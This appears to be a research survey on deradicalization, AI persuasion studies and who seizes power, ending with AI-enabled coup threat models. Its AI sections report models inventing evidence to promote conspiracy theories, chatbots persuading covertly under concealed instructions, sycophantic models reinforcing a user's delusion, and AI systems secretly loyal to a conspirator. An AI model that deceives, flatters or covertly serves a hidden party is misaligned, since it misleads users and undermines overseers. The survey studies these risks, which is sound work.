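The most detailed evaluation of a deradicalization programme comes from Sri Lanka. The Liberation Tigers of Tamil Eelam, or Tamil Tigers, fought for an independent Tamil state from 1983 until the army destroyed them in 2009. The government then sent about 12,000 people to rehabilitation centres. It separated leaders from followers and offered the followers schooling, job training, counselling, art and yoga. Successful Tamils, such as athletes and film stars, mentored them. In Kruglanski's terms, the programme offered them peaceful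 ways to matter.

*Deradicalizing Detained Terrorists* (Webber, Kruglanski and colleagues, 2018) compared 490 detainees in the full programme with 111 who received only a minimal version. At the start and end of a year, detainees answered five questions about support for violent extremism and eleven about shame, humiliation and insignificance, according to Pacific Standard's *Deradicalizing Terrorists Can Work*. Support for extremism fell more in the full programme than in the minimal version. In an earlier analysis of a small part of the sample, support for armed struggle had fallen significantly after about nine months in the full programme and had not changed in the comparison group.

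In a second study, 179 former fighters who had been through the programme were significantly less extreme than 144 similar Tamils who had never fought. Former fighters who kept in touch with other former Tigers were more extreme than those who did not.

The researchers did not assign detainees to the two versions at random. The comparison group resembled the others in many ways, but it came from one facility, where conditions may have differed. The more serious problem is that the detainees answered questions about their loyalty while the state held them. Ilankai Tamil Sangam's *Confronting the Truth about Sri Lanka's Post-war 'Rehabilitation' Program*, a critique on a Tamil advocacy site, points out that staff were present during the surveys. It cites reports by UN investigators and others of torture and sexual violence in the centres, and says that two of the study's authors had led or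 advised the programme.

Fear alone would not explain why the full programme had a bigger effect, since detainees in both groups had reason to be afraid. But people who had spent a year in classes and counselling would have learned which answers the staff wanted. Fear could more easily explain the second study's results. Many former detainees had to report regularly to the authorities and received unannounced home visits, so they had more reason than their neighbours to sound moderate.

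It is also unclear how many of them had been extremists. Officials had told Tamils in internment camps to give themselves up if they had spent "even a day" with the Tigers, who had forced many people to join. By the government's own count, only 1,351 of the detainees had held leadership roles or been extensively involved in operations.

Finally, the Tigers had lost completely. In *Review of Evidence*, a survey of research on prison programmes, Basra (2022) rates Sri Lanka's programme as the most effective but notes that its graduates had no armed movement to rejoin. An older comparison of programmes, summarised in *Terrorist de-radicalization shows promise, comprehensive study finds* (2010), also found that they work best once the insurgents have lost political momentum.

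Kruglanski himself describes a more limited change among some of the most committed fighters. In Daily FT's *Addressing psychological needs vital*, he says that women from the Black Tigers, the movement's suicide unit, were often still proud of their willingness to die for the cause but were ready to start a new life without the Tigers.

### What reoffending rates measure

Governments usually judge their programmes by how many released prisoners are later convicted of another terrorist offence. Reviews up to about 2010 suggested that this rate was below 5% on average, according to the Combating Terrorism Center's *Disengagement or Deradicalization*. If 95% of prisoners would avoid reconviction anyway, a programme with no effect could still report a 95% success rate.

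Reconviction rates also miss everyone who returns to terrorism without getting caught. Suppose 20 of 100 released prisoners rejoin their group and the courts convict a quarter of them. The reconviction rate is 5%, although 20% returned. Basra therefore prefers to measure re-engagement, meaning any return to terrorist activity. But researchers disagree about whether someone who once planned attacks and now only shares propaganda counts as a failure.

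The memoirs give a much higher figure, with about 58% of departures followed by a return. *Returning to the Fight* (2021) counts 185 periods of involvement and 170 departures among the same 87 authors. Each author had one first period, so the other 98 were returns. This isn't a fair estimate for prisoners in general, because people with long and eventful careers are more likely to write memoirs. The study found that people were more likely to return if they kept their radical beliefs or their old associates, and less likely as they got older. Marriage, children and jobs did not commonly protect people from returning, at least in the short term, once the study accounted for beliefs and associates. Changing someone's mind therefore matters, even though few people leave because their minds have changed.

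American forces in Iraq reported that they re-detained a much smaller share of the people they released after introducing religious dialogue, job training and family visits at their detention camps in 2007. They re-detained about 7% of those released from 2004 to 2007 (3,145 of 43,319), compared with 0.3% of those released between September 2007 and May 2008 (28 of 8,546). But the later group had been free for only months when the count ended. The insurgency was also changing, and American forces were moving away from mass detention.

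Some programmes improve their results by choosing easier cases. The Mishal centre in Pakistan's Swat Valley reported that only 1% of the 1,478 people it released between 2010 and 2015 had reoffended. The centre had refused to admit Taliban members with "blood on their hands", and nobody independent has checked the figure. According to the Hoover Institution, Saudi Arabia's better-known programme acknowledged that eleven graduates had returned to terrorism. One graduate, Said Ali al-Shihri, became the deputy leader of al-Qaeda in Yemen.

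Basra points out that no one has a reliable test for concealed beliefs. Usman Khan, convicted in Britain of planning terrorism, took part in rehabilitation programmes in prison and after his release. In November 2019 he attended a prisoner-education event in London and murdered two people there.

### Do exit programmes work?

Most countries have little idea whether their programmes work. Bjørgo and Horgan complained in their 2009 book that most governments were "only releasing the data they consider convenient to make public" (quoted in FDD 2010). The evidence had improved only slightly by 2022. Basra found 34 studies of prison programmes worldwide. Four had any kind of control group, and none assigned prisoners at random.

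Jugl, Lösel and colleagues (2021), in *Psychosocial Prevention Programs against Radicalization and Extremism*, searched about 14,000 reports and found nine usable evaluations of such programmes, only one of them a randomised trial. The average effect was half a standard deviation (0.50). If scores follow a bell curve, the average participant would end up less extreme than about 69% of people who had not taken part. That would be a substantial change, but the researchers warn that most of the evaluations were weak. Several also covered students or other people who had never joined an extremist group. A 2026 book drawing on research from 31 countries also finds positive results, including for programmes that help people leave extremism, according to the bookseller Bokus (2026). The book also calls for more research, which suggests that the evidence is still thin.

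Norway started an exit programme for the far right in 1997, and Sweden and Germany soon followed. These programmes typically help people who want to leave with practical problems such as housing, work and protection from former comrades. EXIT-Germany has claimed that only about 3% of its clients relapse. But clients usually approach it themselves, so most have already begun to leave, and the low rate is weak evidence of what would happen to a committed neo-Nazi who had not asked for help. Some clients may also keep much of their ideology. *Disengaged but Still Radical?*, a study of ten Canadians who had left violent racist skinhead groups, found that radical beliefs persisted after they left.

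Nagih Ibrahim, who helped turn Egypt's Islamic Group against violence, seems to have had less success with strangers. In 2013 he went to Indonesia with two other clerics to give jihadist prisoners a three-hour course. The prison service called it a success, but researchers who interviewed the prisoners found no apparent effect.

### Would the same pressures work on a ruler?

*Terrorist Transformations* (2022) found from memoirs and interviews that leaders of terrorist groups are less likely to leave than other members, because they have invested more and have fewer alternatives. A ruler is a more extreme case. In Rusbult's model, suppose a ruler's investments are worth 10 and the alternatives are worth 0, because successors might put the ruler on trial. Even if satisfaction fell to −8, far below the unhappy member's, commitment would be −8 − 0 + 10 = 2, and the ruler would stay.

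The usual push factors would also work differently for a ruler. A ruler who grows disillusioned with comrades can purge them instead of leaving. A ruler who tires of the work can delegate it, and frightened subordinates may hide the failures that would disillusion anyone else. Sarah's doubts took hold after prison separated her from the group, but a ruler remains surrounded by people who depend on the regime. Ieng Sary did leave the Khmer Rouge, but by then it had been out of power for 17 years.

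A ruler who thinks the strategy is wrong can change it and stay, while a militant who thinks so may have no choice but to leave. Rulers also sometimes give up power when they can expect a safe and respected life afterwards. Julius Nyerere moved millions of Tanzanian peasants into collective villages in the 1970s, often by force, and farm output suffered. He stepped down as president in 1985, chaired the ruling party for another five years, and was honoured as an elder statesman in retirement. He admitted to mistakes in carrying out the policy but never stopped believing in socialism.

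## Can conversation with an AI change entrenched beliefs?

In 2024 three researchers reported that about eight minutes of conversation with an AI chatbot had made many conspiracy believers less sure of their beliefs, and that the effect had not faded two months later. Many psychologists had expected these believers to be as hard to persuade as members of extremist movements, who seldom leave because someone has out-argued them. Conspiracy beliefs seemed to meet a need, such as the need for security or for a sense of being special.

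### Eight minutes with a chatbot

For *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that convinced them. OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo condensed each theory into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers then gave the model the participant's reasons and told it to argue against the theory. After three rounds of messages, the participant rated the statement again. A control group talked to the model about something unrelated, and both groups knew they were talking to an AI.

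The two main experiments included 2,190 believers. Compared with the control group, belief fell by 16.8 points more in the first experiment and 12.3 points more in the second. The researchers followed up with participants from the first experiment after ten days and again after two months, and found no significant change in belief since the end of the conversation. The method also worked on recent political theories, such as claims of fraud in the 2020 presidential election. Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION* reports that a professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the model's claims as true and none as false.

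Most participants still believed their theory afterwards, though less firmly. In the first experiment, 27% of those who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint of the scale, compared with 2% of the control group. The effect was smaller among people who said the theory was extremely important to how they saw the world. Their belief fell by 5.8 points (95% interval 0.3 to 11.4), so the evidence is weakest for the people whose beliefs were most entrenched.

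### Do facts or manner do the work?

The chatbot was polite, patient and apparently neutral, as well as well informed. To find out which of these qualities mattered, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026), in *Just the Facts*, changed the conversation in one respect at a time:

| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Standard | 10.9 |
| The AI informs without trying to persuade | 11.6 |
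| The AI's replies are about half as long | 13.8 |
| Participants expect a debate | 11.9 |
| Participants know the AI will try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI tries to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |

Only the last version clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the AI relied more on stories and appeals to empathy, which did little to lower belief. In a second experiment, a single message that answered the participant's own reasons lowered belief by 11.8 points, compared with 14.6 for a full conversation and 1.4 for a chat about an unrelated topic. The AI's manner might still have a modest effect, because the first experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points.

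Costello and colleagues suggest that people might persuade as well as an AI does if they could supply the same evidence. But a believer may raise any of hundreds of details about a collapsed building or a vaccine trial, and hardly anyone can answer them all.

In the same research, participants who said that most or all of the people close to them agreed with the theory still lowered their belief by 7.3 points more than the control group. People who scored low on an open-mindedness questionnaire shifted less than others, but still by about 12 points. However, they answered the questionnaire after the conversation, and they had all agreed to take part in a study.

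Conversation with an AI can reduce belief in conspiracy theories even when few facts are available. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, tested such conversations within days of two shootings, the attempt on Donald Trump's life in July 2024 and the killing of the activist Charlie Kirk in September 2025. The conversations reduced belief by about 7 points after each shooting, and worked better than a fixed list of what investigators had established. After the Trump shooting, when almost nothing was known about the gunman's motives, the AI relied less on evidence and more on pointing out how much was still unknown. The conversations about Kirk had no effect on support for political violence, but very few participants supported it to begin with.

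### Why the backfire effect mostly disappeared

These results would be surprising if corrections usually strengthened the beliefs they were meant to correct. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that American conservatives who read a correction saying that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction became more likely to believe that it had them. They called this the backfire effect, and it became a popular explanation for why facts don't change people's minds.

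Ethan Porter and Thomas Wood then looked for the backfire effect on many more issues. According to Poynter (2016), their early results covered 36 issues and showed backfire on only one, weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, where a simpler wording of the correction seems to have removed it. *The Elusive Backfire Effect* (Wood and Porter, 2017) expanded the tests to 52 issues and more than 10,100 people, and found no correction that reliably made people more wrong.

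Another version of the theory held that repeating a myth to correct it makes it more familiar, so people later remember it as true. *Can corrections spread misinformation to new audiences?* notes that the only clear demonstration of this came from an unpublished manuscript. *Correcting vaccine misinformation* reports a failure to replicate a similar finding about vaccines, and points to unreliable measurement as one cause of apparent backfire. Someone who answers a single question carelessly may rate a belief at 60 one day and 70 the next without having changed their mind. In a small study, a few such answers can look like a belief growing stronger.

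The absence of backfire from corrections is no reason to expect that offers of money would win over Israeli settlers or Palestinian refugees, since accepting a correction doesn't involve selling something sacred.

### The same method can spread false beliefs

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a conspiracy theory and told an AI to argue either for it or against it. They first used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o with almost all of its safeguards removed. Belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. The standard version of GPT-4o was about as effective in both directions. Participants rated the AI that promoted the theory as more informative and less adversarial than the one that debunked it.

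One participant was 49% confident that the government was spraying chemicals from aircraft to control behaviour. That rose to 99% after GPT-4o supplied invented evidence, then fell to 10% after a second conversation corrected the false claims. Corrections generally left people believing the theory less than they had at the start. However, these participants were corrected immediately, and in everyday life corrections may come late or never.

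Debunking conspiracy theories still had some advantages over promoting them. Arguments against the theories produced shifts of 40 points or more in 16% of participants, compared with 7% for arguments in favour. When the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments, it became about two thirds less effective at promoting the theories, while its effectiveness at debunking them hardly changed. It could still mislead people by selecting true facts and leaving out their context.

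The researchers also gave four newer models permission to invent evidence. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 mostly did as instructed and raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2 usually refused or argued against the theory, and belief fell by 14 points. Whether an AI corrects people or deceives them therefore depends largely on its developers and on whoever writes its instructions.

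### Opinions about policy

Facts can show that the moon landing wasn't faked, but they can't settle a disagreement about taxes or immigration on their own, because views on those issues also depend on what people want. AI can still change such views in the short term. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models on 19,145 people and found that the models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements.

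Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with skilled human persuaders. Participants in Britain rated a policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The figures below show how far each kind of persuader moved them, compared with a chat about something non-political:

| Persuader | Average shift (points) |
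|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | about 13–14 |

The AI's advantage came mainly from the amount of information it could produce. Its replies averaged 294 words and began almost at once, while debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than the coached debaters. The number of factual claims in a conversation predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants were very poor at noticing a persuader's false claims.

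Most of the change had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues questioned people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. The conspiracy experiment followed people for only two months, so we can't conclude from the two results that changes in factual beliefs last longer than changes in policy opinions. That is plausible, though, because people keep hearing arguments on both sides of a live political issue.

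*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizeable effects on behaviour as well as opinion. In another of Hackenburg's experiments, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence, but neither had a detectable effect when participants made a new decision roughly four and a half months later.

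All these people had agreed to an openly persuasive conversation. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 participants a chatbot to use as they liked for eight weeks. For some participants, the chatbot secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up. This moved opinion by the equivalent of 1 percentage point. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had a single openly persuasive conversation, which moved opinion by the equivalent of 21 points. Covert argument may have had little effect partly because people seldom raised the subject, but they would seldom raise it in most ordinary chatbot use either.

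Tadepalli draws a similar lesson in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), writing in the subtitle that AIs "can't make you listen". If a conversation moves people by 13 points but only one voter in a hundred agrees to have it, average opinion moves by 0.13 points. Simon also says in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don’t panic, yet* (2026) that it may be hard to turn persuasive ability into influence outside the laboratory.

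People can also become more guarded. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) describes an experiment in which a campaign's chatbot argued for a policy. Some participants first saw its actual instructions, including an order to conceal its purpose, and this made it less persuasive. Conspiracy believers who knew the AI would try to change their minds shifted their beliefs almost as much as the others, but nobody had told them it was meant to hide anything. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) suggests that even a brief warning helps.

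Hostility between parties can change even when policy views don't. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026) varied a chatbot's supposed party and its position separately, so that some people talked with, for example, a "Republican" chatbot that defended a typically Democratic policy. Conversations like this reduced polarization, but participants' own positions barely moved, and most of the effects had disappeared a month later.

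### Moral judgments and sacred values

Evidence about values is much thinner. Teng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, asked 53 people in Hong Kong to rate how immoral various acts were, such as a manager promoting an incompetent relative. A chatbot tried, without telling them, to make some of their judgments stricter or more lenient. On a nine-point scale, the average rating rose from 3.2 to 4.4 for judgments it tried to make stricter and fell from 7.5 to 7.0 for those it tried to soften. The changes were still there two weeks later.

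The chatbot always pushed judgments towards the middle of the scale, arguing for leniency when the first rating was high and for strictness when it was low. Extreme ratings tend to move towards the middle when people answer a second time, even without persuasion. Teng and colleagues say that further analyses ruled this out as the explanation, but a design that also pushed some people towards the extremes would have been more convincing. Judging one act of favouritism more leniently is also a much smaller change than giving up a moral principle.

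The closest evidence on extremist belief concerns antisemitism. In *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories*, Rabb, Levontin and colleagues found that talking with an AI, which had already reduced belief in other conspiracy theories, also reduced belief in antisemitic ones. These theories have helped to justify persecution for centuries, so weakening them could matter a great deal. But someone can stop believing that Jews secretly control the banks and still dislike Jews.

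None of these experiments asked people to give up a sacred value or specifically recruited participants from violent movements. A test could use methods from earlier research on sacred values, such as asking people before and after a conversation with an AI whether any benefit could justify giving up a piece of land. Until someone does this, AI's success in weakening false beliefs is weak evidence that it could change a fanatic's ultimate goals.

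### Flattery and delusion

An AI can also make people more certain of what they already think. Smithsonian Magazine describes an experiment in which American voters talked to a chatbot that supported either Donald Trump or Kamala Harris. Trump supporters who talked to the pro-Harris chatbot moved almost four points towards her, but people whose chatbot shared their preference held their views more strongly afterwards.

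Ordinary chatbots often agree with users without being told to, partly because developers train them on ratings from people who like agreement. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it flattered users too much. Myra Cheng and colleagues (2025) tested eleven leading models, which endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when users described deceiving or harming someone. After discussing a personal conflict with a flattering model, participants were surer they were right and less willing to make amends. They also trusted the flattering model more.

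Steve Rathje and colleagues (2025) found the same preference in politics. Agreeable chatbots made people's views more extreme and more certain, while disagreeable ones had the opposite effect. Yet people enjoyed the agreeable ones more and tended to choose them. The agreeable chatbots hardened opinions mainly by presenting one-sided facts, and people enjoyed them mainly because they were validating. Developers have since replaced the models in these experiments, so the figures may not describe today's systems.

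In rare cases, a chatbot's agreement can support a delusion. In 2025 Allan Brooks, a recruiter living near Toronto, spent about 300 hours in three weeks discussing mathematics with ChatGPT, which convinced him that he had made a world-changing discovery. He repeatedly asked whether he was deluded, and ChatGPT reassured him. He stopped believing in the discovery after describing it to Google's Gemini, which told him the idea was almost certainly baseless.

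Nobody knows how common such cases are. OpenAI estimated in October 2025 that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, that would be about 560,000 people. Many of them would have been ill anyway, so the figure can't show how often chatbots cause delusions or make them worse.

### A ruler who controls the chatbot

In the most successful experiments, researchers chose the AI, told it to disagree with the participant, and paid the participant to take part. A ruler could choose the AI, write its instructions, and end the conversation at any time. None of these studies tested people with great power, and earlier experiments on power suggest that such people may take less advice than others.

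If one model insisted on correcting the ruler, the ruler could switch to another, as Brooks did for the opposite reason. A ruler who controlled an AI company could also have its engineers remove a model's safeguards, as the researchers did with GPT-4o. Officials might secretly set up the system to argue with the ruler, but eight weeks of covert argument achieved very little with ordinary users. An official would also take a much greater risk than a researcher.

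The same control would give a ruler more influence over everyone else. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that companies that build persuasive AI could gain power by deciding which positions their models argue for. A government in charge of those models could do the same, and its subjects would find it harder than the ruler would to switch to another model.

A ruler who wanted the truth could still benefit from a chatbot, which doesn't risk execution and might report things that frightened subordinates would hide, such as a bad harvest. AI has also been best at changing factual beliefs, some of which are very dangerous. For example, leaders who order mass killings often promote the conspiracy theory that their victims are plotting against the state.

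An AI needs reliable information to refute a ruler's belief in hidden traitors, and the ruler may have destroyed most of it. An AI that read the files of S-21, the Khmer Rouge prison, would have found thousands of forced confessions that seemed to justify the purge. Even if it had recognized that they were false and persuaded Pol Pot that the network of traitors did not exist, he might have called off the purge but kept the same plan for Cambodia. Lenin similarly gave up requisitioning grain without giving up communism.

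## Are ideologues or opportunists likelier to seize absolute power, and does AI change the odds?

Lenin wanted power mainly to bring about communism, while King Leopold II of Belgium wanted the Congo mainly for its rubber and ivory. Most people who seize power are harder to classify, and scholars disagree even about some of the best-documented cases. Forecasts about who might use AI to take over depend partly on whether ideologues or opportunists have more often succeeded in the past.

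### Was Stalin a believer?

Trotsky, who lost a power struggle to Stalin, portrayed him as a mediocre official who owed his rise to the party bureaucracy and cared little for ideas. Much of Stalin's behaviour fits this picture. In the mid-1920s he sided with Nikolai Bukharin, who wanted to keep the New Economic Policy, against rivals who wanted faster industrialisation. After beating them, he adopted much of their programme and turned on Bukharin. He signed a pact with Hitler in 1939. In 1943 he dissolved the Communist International, which was supposed to spread the revolution, and let the Orthodox Church elect a patriarch again.

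The historian Stephen Kotkin argues in his biography of Stalin (2014 and 2017) that Stalin was a committed Marxist. As a young man Stalin joined an illegal movement in which he could expect prison and exile rather than a career. The Soviet archives show that he and his colleagues used the same Marxist language in private as in public. Kotkin's best evidence is the decision to force the peasants into collective farms, which risked famine and unrest in a largely peasant army and endangered Stalin's own position. Kotkin thinks Stalin took the risk because he believed socialism could not survive in the towns while capitalism flourished in the countryside.

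Nearly all of this evidence has another possible explanation. People around a dangerous ruler watch their words in private too. Collectivisation gave the state control of the grain and helped Stalin defeat Bukharin, so someone who only wanted power might also have favoured it. But the pact with Hitler doesn't prove Stalin was a cynic, since Lenin had also made large concessions without giving up his goal. Kotkin is more convincing about collectivisation, because Stalin could have beaten Bukharin in safer ways.

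Stalin may also have thought that the revolution depended on him, in which case he would have believed that anything that strengthened him served the cause. A good test of his motives would be a case where the doctrine required him to give up power. Lenin had recommended removing him as general secretary, and Stalin offered to resign several times in the 1920s, but his colleagues always refused. These offers don't show whether he was a believer or a schemer, because he may have meant them or may have known that his colleagues would refuse.

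### Other tests of sincerity

Researchers can compare what a movement promised before victory with what it did afterwards. In a 2025 book, the political scientist Kai Thaler argues that rebel movements' ideas shape how they govern. According to UC Santa Barbara's *Why some rebel victories build states and others break them*, he accepts that natural resources and foreign support matter, but finds that rebels who have them can still govern very differently depending on their ideology. If rebel ideology were only propaganda, it should not predict how rebels govern. However, leaders who don't believe in their movement's ideology may still keep their promises because their followers would otherwise turn on them.

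Another test is whether leaders make sacrifices for their doctrine. In *The Extremist's Advantage in Civil Wars*, the political scientist Barbara Walter (2017) treats most of what rebels say about ideology as "cheap talk". The Iraqi Kurdish group Ansar al-Islam, for example, spent years distinguishing itself from Islamic State and then merged with it in 2014. Walter thinks people can learn more about leaders who adopt an extreme ideology, because those leaders have to live by demanding rules, as Osama bin Laden did. But a leader who expects those sacrifices to bring power has a selfish reason to make them.

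Labels can also make the reasoning circular. Joyce and Fortna, in *Extremism and Terrorism*, point out that researchers often call rebel groups extremist because they do extreme things, and then treat extremism as the explanation. They instead define extremism by how far a group's goals are from the status quo. Similarly, anyone who calls a ruler a fanatic because he killed millions can't then cite those killings as evidence that fanatics kill more.

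Some people may also change from one type to the other. Experiments on cognitive dissonance suggest that people drift towards views they have defended, so an opportunist who preaches a doctrine for thirty years may come to believe much of it.

### Why ideologues might win

Ideologues have more reason than opportunists to try to seize power, and to try again after failing, because a goal such as abolishing private property requires control of a state. Someone who mainly wants wealth and status can get them more safely as a minister or a banker than by attempting a revolution. Fidel Castro's first attack on the Cuban regime, in 1953, was a disaster. In 1956 he returned by boat with 81 men, and the army killed, captured or scattered all but about twenty of them within days. He took power just over two years later. But his comrade Che Guevara was just as persistent in Bolivia and died there in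 1967, and historians write much less about the many believers who persisted and lost.

People who think a perfect society is at stake may also use methods that others reject, such as terror. This gives them an advantage over scrupulous opponents, but not over an opportunist who has no scruples either.

Walter explains how an extreme ideology can help rebels compete, especially when many groups want the same recruits, people know little about the leaders, and the courts are weak. Religious extremists can promise recruits a reward in paradise, which uses none of the group's resources. Strict rules put off people who might desert or change sides, and reassure civilians that the leaders won't become corrupt in office. Even moderates may therefore support an extremist group that seems likely to win.

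Studies of recruits support part of this argument. Jeremy Weinstein argued in *Resources and the Information Problem in Rebel Recruitment* that rebel groups with plenty of money attract opportunists who care little about long-term goals. *A cause to fight* (2025) found that among British volunteers who fought for the Republic in the Spanish Civil War, the more ideologically committed men gave up more income to enlist and tended to receive more dangerous tasks. They made better soldiers, but the Republic lost the war.

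It is much less clear that ideology helps a whole movement win. Krcmaric (2018), in *Article Review 95*, objects that Walter says little about the costs of extremism, such as the American drone strikes that killed many leaders of Islamic State and al-Qaeda. Among rebel groups active between 1989 and 2011, those that recruited more through ideology than through material rewards were no more likely to win or reach a settlement. Walter reports that by 2016 about 65% of the major militant groups in Iraq, and 30% of those in Syria, had not adopted Salafi jihadism, the extreme ideology she studied.

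Her argument also doesn't require leaders to believe what they preach. Islamic State's early leadership included religious zealots, discontented tribesmen and former members of Saddam Hussein's secular regime. Walter thinks such a movement needs some true believers, but they don't have to be in charge. An opportunist who can pass for a believer could gain most of the same advantages.

### Why opportunists might win

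Social revolutions produced only about 5% of the authoritarian regimes in Lachapelle and colleagues' data for 1900 to 2015. The rest had many origins, including military coups, foreign conquest, and elected leaders who abolished real elections.

Coups also succeed more often than rebellions. Jonathan Powell and Clayton Thyne counted 457 coup attempts between 1950 and 2010, and about half succeeded. Rebels have won nearly a quarter of civil wars since 1945, according to Talking Policy's *When Rebels Win* (2026). Several rebel groups may fight in the same war, so the average group's chances are lower still.

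Position explains much of this difference. In AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, who studies AI and political power at Forethought, notes that very senior officers stage most military coups. A general already commands troops, and when a general claims to be winning, other officers take the claim seriously. Insiders are also the main danger to dictators. The political scientist Milan Svolik found that coups removed 205 of the 303 authoritarian rulers who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Someone with radical beliefs and no official position usually has to take a slower and riskier route.

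The route someone takes to power is a poor guide to their motives. Ideologues have taken power in a coup, as communist officers did in Afghanistan in 1978, and by appointment, as Hitler did when he became chancellor. Mexico's revolutionaries, on the other hand, were mostly pragmatists. Ideologues probably founded more than 5% of autocracies, but nobody has a good estimate.

Ideologues also seem to be more common among the few rulers who came close to absolute power, such as Stalin, Hitler, Mao and Pol Pot. But Rafael Trujillo in the Dominican Republic and Idi Amin in Uganda dominated their countries without much of a doctrine. Saparmurat Niyazov ran Turkmenistan for the Soviet Communist Party, stayed in charge after independence, and only then invented a doctrine, making drivers pass a test on his book of spiritual guidance.

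### The arithmetic of selection

Even if ideologues are rare among people who could seize power, they may be common among those who succeed. Suppose that, across many countries and decades, 1,000 people are in a position to make an attempt. One in ten is an ideologue, and the rest are opportunists. Ideologues make an attempt 20% of the time and opportunists 10% of the time. When they try, ideologues succeed 20% of the time and opportunists 10%. The number of winners would be:

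- ideologues: 100 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 4
- opportunists: 900 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 9

Ideologues would make up 4 of the 13 winners, or 31%. The result changes if they lose one or both of their advantages:

| Ideologues' advantage | Ideologues who win | Opportunists who win | Ideologues' share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Twice as likely to try and twice as likely to succeed | 4 | 9 | 31% |
| Twice as likely to try | 2 | 9 | 18% |
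| None | 1 | 9 | 10% |

More generally, if ideologues are a fraction *p* of contenders, *a* times as likely to try and *s* times as likely to succeed, their share of winners is:

*pas* ÷ (*pas* + 1 − *p*)

When *p* is 0.1, *a* × *s* would have to be 9 for ideologues to be half of the winners. The share of contenders who are ideologues matters just as much. With both of the original advantages, ideologues would be 12% of winners if they were one in thirty contenders, and 67% if they were one in three.

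These numbers are invented, and the evidence doesn't even settle whether *s* is above 1, since insiders seem to have better chances than outsiders. Dividing people into two types is also a simplification, because a real contender may want both a new society and personal wealth.

### Narcissism and psychopathy in rulers

Competition for power may favour certain personalities, whatever the contenders believe. Psychologists often study three "dark" traits: narcissism (a grandiose need for admiration), Machiavellianism (a readiness to manipulate others) and psychopathy (callousness combined with impulsiveness). Some add sadism, the enjoyment of cruelty.

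Researchers study dictators' personalities by asking other people to describe them, because dictators rarely take personality tests. The psychologists Frederick Coolidge and Daniel Segal used a questionnaire on personality disorders. Five academic experts filled it in for Hitler, eleven Iraqis who had known Saddam Hussein filled it in for him, and one South Korean expert filled it in for Kim Jong-il. All three scored high for sadistic, paranoid, antisocial and narcissistic traits. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros (2020) used ratings by political experts to compare 14 autocrats with more than a hundred other leaders who had competed in elections. On average, the experts rated the autocrats as less agreeable and higher in narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

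The experts knew what these rulers had done, which is a serious problem. Someone who knows that Saddam Hussein ordered torture will probably rate him as sadistic, so the rating can't independently explain the torture. Experts may also judge leaders more harshly when they dislike their politics. Even accurate ratings would not show what these men were like before they had power.

Democracies may select for some of the same traits. Biographers' ratings suggest that American presidents have been higher in grandiose narcissism than the general population. Autocrats may therefore differ from ordinary people partly because certain traits help people succeed in any kind of politics.

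We also can't infer from a ruler's dark traits whether he is an ideologue. A narcissist can sincerely believe in a doctrine, particularly one that gives him a heroic role. People who seize power are probably more ruthless and self-important than average, but the evidence doesn't show by how much.

### Who could attempt an AI-enabled coup?

In *AI-enabled coups* (2025), Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar describe three ways in which advanced AI could help a small group seize power:

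- Singular loyalties: a leader replaces soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only that leader.
- Secret loyalties: someone builds AI systems that appear to serve their official users but secretly serve a conspirator, and armies or governments then adopt them.
- Exclusive access: a few people control AI that is far better than anyone else's at tasks such as planning, hacking or designing weapons.

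They worry most about heads of state, leaders of AI companies and military officers. These people would start with different advantages and face different obstacles:

| Position | Main advantage | Main obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Head of state | Legal authority over the army and the civil service | Courts, legislators and officials who still have the power to refuse |
| Leader of an AI company | Early access to the best models and control over how they are trained | No army, and employees or auditors who might discover the plan |
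| Senior officer | Command of troops and military AI systems | Rival officers, and safeguards built into the systems |

The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025) estimates a 10% chance of such a coup within 30 years. This is a personal judgment, since nobody has carried out a coup of this kind. The past frequency of coups is also a poor guide, because they are rare in established democracies and the leading AI companies are based in one.

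### Does AI remove the ideologue's edge?

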